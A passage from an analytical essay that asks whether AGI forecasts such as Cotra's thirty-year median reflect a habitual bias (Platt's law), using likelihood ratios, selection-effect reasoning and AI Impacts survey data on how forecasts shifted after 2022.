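Cotra's row is very close to Platt's law. If she had held these beliefs for twenty years and updated them correctly, critics could have accused her of always saying thirty years. The simplified calculation avoids this drift in the predicted date only because it treats the amount of computation needed as known. If a forecaster allows that AGI might need far more computation than expected, each year without AGI makes the higher estimates more likely.

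Reasonable uncertainty explains a constant thirty-year forecast less well when conditions are changing. Between 1990 and 2020, computers became much faster, and companies put far more money and people into AI. These changes should have raised forecasters' estimates of the yearly chance of achieving AGI, unless they also learned that the problem was harder than they had thought. Moravec learned something like this from his robots, but few other forecasters have recorded such a reason.

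### How much one match can prove

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Open Philanthropy suggests that its forecast could match Platt's law by "sheer coincidence". Whether this is believable depends on how often an unbiased forecast would be near thirty years.

Suppose, for illustration, that unbiased forecasters' medians are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100 years, so that a median between 10 and 20 years is as likely as one between 20 and 40. The share between 25 and 35 years is then log(35/25) / log(100/10), or about 15%. Suppose also that forecasters biased toward thirty years give medians in that band 60% of the time. A biased forecaster is then about four times as likely as an unbiased one to give a median in that band. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that Cotra was biased should raise it to about 50% after seeing her median.

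That would be a large effect for a single number, but the 60% is probably too high. Only three of the fourteen famous forecasts with a known distance, or 21%, put AGI 25 to 35 years ahead. If the supposed habit produces a match only that often, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and a suspicion of 20% rises only to about 27%.

The ratio also falls if the critic decides what counts as a match after seeing the forecast. The figure is twenty years in Bostrom's version of the law, and Karnofsky thought a fairer objection would have referred to "a few decades". Suppose any median from 15 to 45 years would have provoked the same accusation. On the logarithmic scale, 48% of unbiased forecasts fall in that range. Even if every biased forecast fell there too, a biased forecaster would be only about twice as likely as an unbiased one to produce a match.

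Picking the forecast afterwards causes a similar problem. Among ten unbiased forecasts, there is a 79% chance that at least one will be within five years of thirty, so anyone who searches through a collection is likely to find a match. This is a smaller problem for Yudkowsky, who probably chose Cotra's report because it was influential. But Open Philanthropy produced other reports, and a charge against the institution has to consider them too.

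If the commenter remembers the three reports correctly, one matched and two did not. The probability of exactly one match in three is 3p(1 − p)², where p is the chance that any one report matches. Under the original assumptions, that probability is 32% for an unbiased institution and 29% for a biased one. The three medians together are therefore very slight evidence against bias.

Davidson's takeoff report came out after Yudkowsky made his accusation in 2021, and leaving it out gives a ratio of about 1.9 in favor of bias. Both calculations also treat the reports as independent, although the authors were colleagues who read each other's work.

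### Whether forecasts respond to news

Biased forecasters and honestly uncertain ones can both keep predicting AGI in thirty years while little happens, but only the honestly uncertain ones will change the number of years when important news arrives. Checking whether forecasts respond to such news is more useful than counting again how many were near thirty years.

Someone who believes AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving should halve their forecast to about 15 years if an advance convinces them that the chance has doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%. If a disappointment instead halves the original 2.3% chance, the forecast should double to about 60 years. The same formula converts the AI Impacts survey medians into the yearly chances that would produce them.

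| Survey | Distance in years | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 37 | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 24 | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 18 | 3.8% |

The implied chance of success in any given year rose by about a fifth in the six years to 2022, by half in the next fourteen months and by another third in the fourteen months after that. Concluding that success in any given year was 50% more likely than they had thought was enough for researchers to bring their date forward by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, without completely changing their minds.

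Before 2022, forecasts responded much less to advances in AI. Public predictions looked much the same before and after 2000, and the researchers surveyed in 2019 kept nearly the same date for human-level AI even though they expected AI to write a bestseller much sooner. The surveys had no question about which advances would change their minds, so it is hard to tell whether they kept the date out of habit or because they had carefully judged that the hardest parts were still unsolved.

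Forecasts about shorter periods are easier to judge. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on various tests. In a comment apparently written by him, he said that nearly everyone underestimated progress on MATH, a test of mathematics problems. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise, and their probabilities were mostly accurate afterwards. This suggests that people can correct bad forecasts, at least when results arrive often enough.

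From 2022 onward, most recorded forecasts of human-level AI moved too. Karnofsky's median went from 39 years away in 2021 to no more than about six in 2025, so the predicted date moved roughly seven years earlier per calendar year (a drift rate of −7). Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A habit of always placing AGI the same number of years away cannot explain changes of that size in both directions.

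Social pressure could explain some of these revisions, because a forecaster who only copied colleagues would have shortened their forecast when the colleagues did so after ChatGPT. Cotra's revision in August 2022 came before ChatGPT, and she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversations rather than to events. To rule out copying, forecasters would have to say in advance which results would change their dates and by how much, and then revise accordingly.

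The changes since 2022 are also consistent with a milder bias, in which people default to a comfortable number when the evidence is weak and abandon it when the evidence becomes strong. Thirty years could have been such a default in 2020, even though hardly anyone treated it as one by 2026. Yudkowsky thought forecasters already had enough evidence in 2020 to abandon it.

Using the published rates of progress would have brought Cotra's date forward by only about five years. A preferred date could have influenced the result more through the weights she gave her six estimates, and no measurement available in 2020 could have shown what those weights should be.
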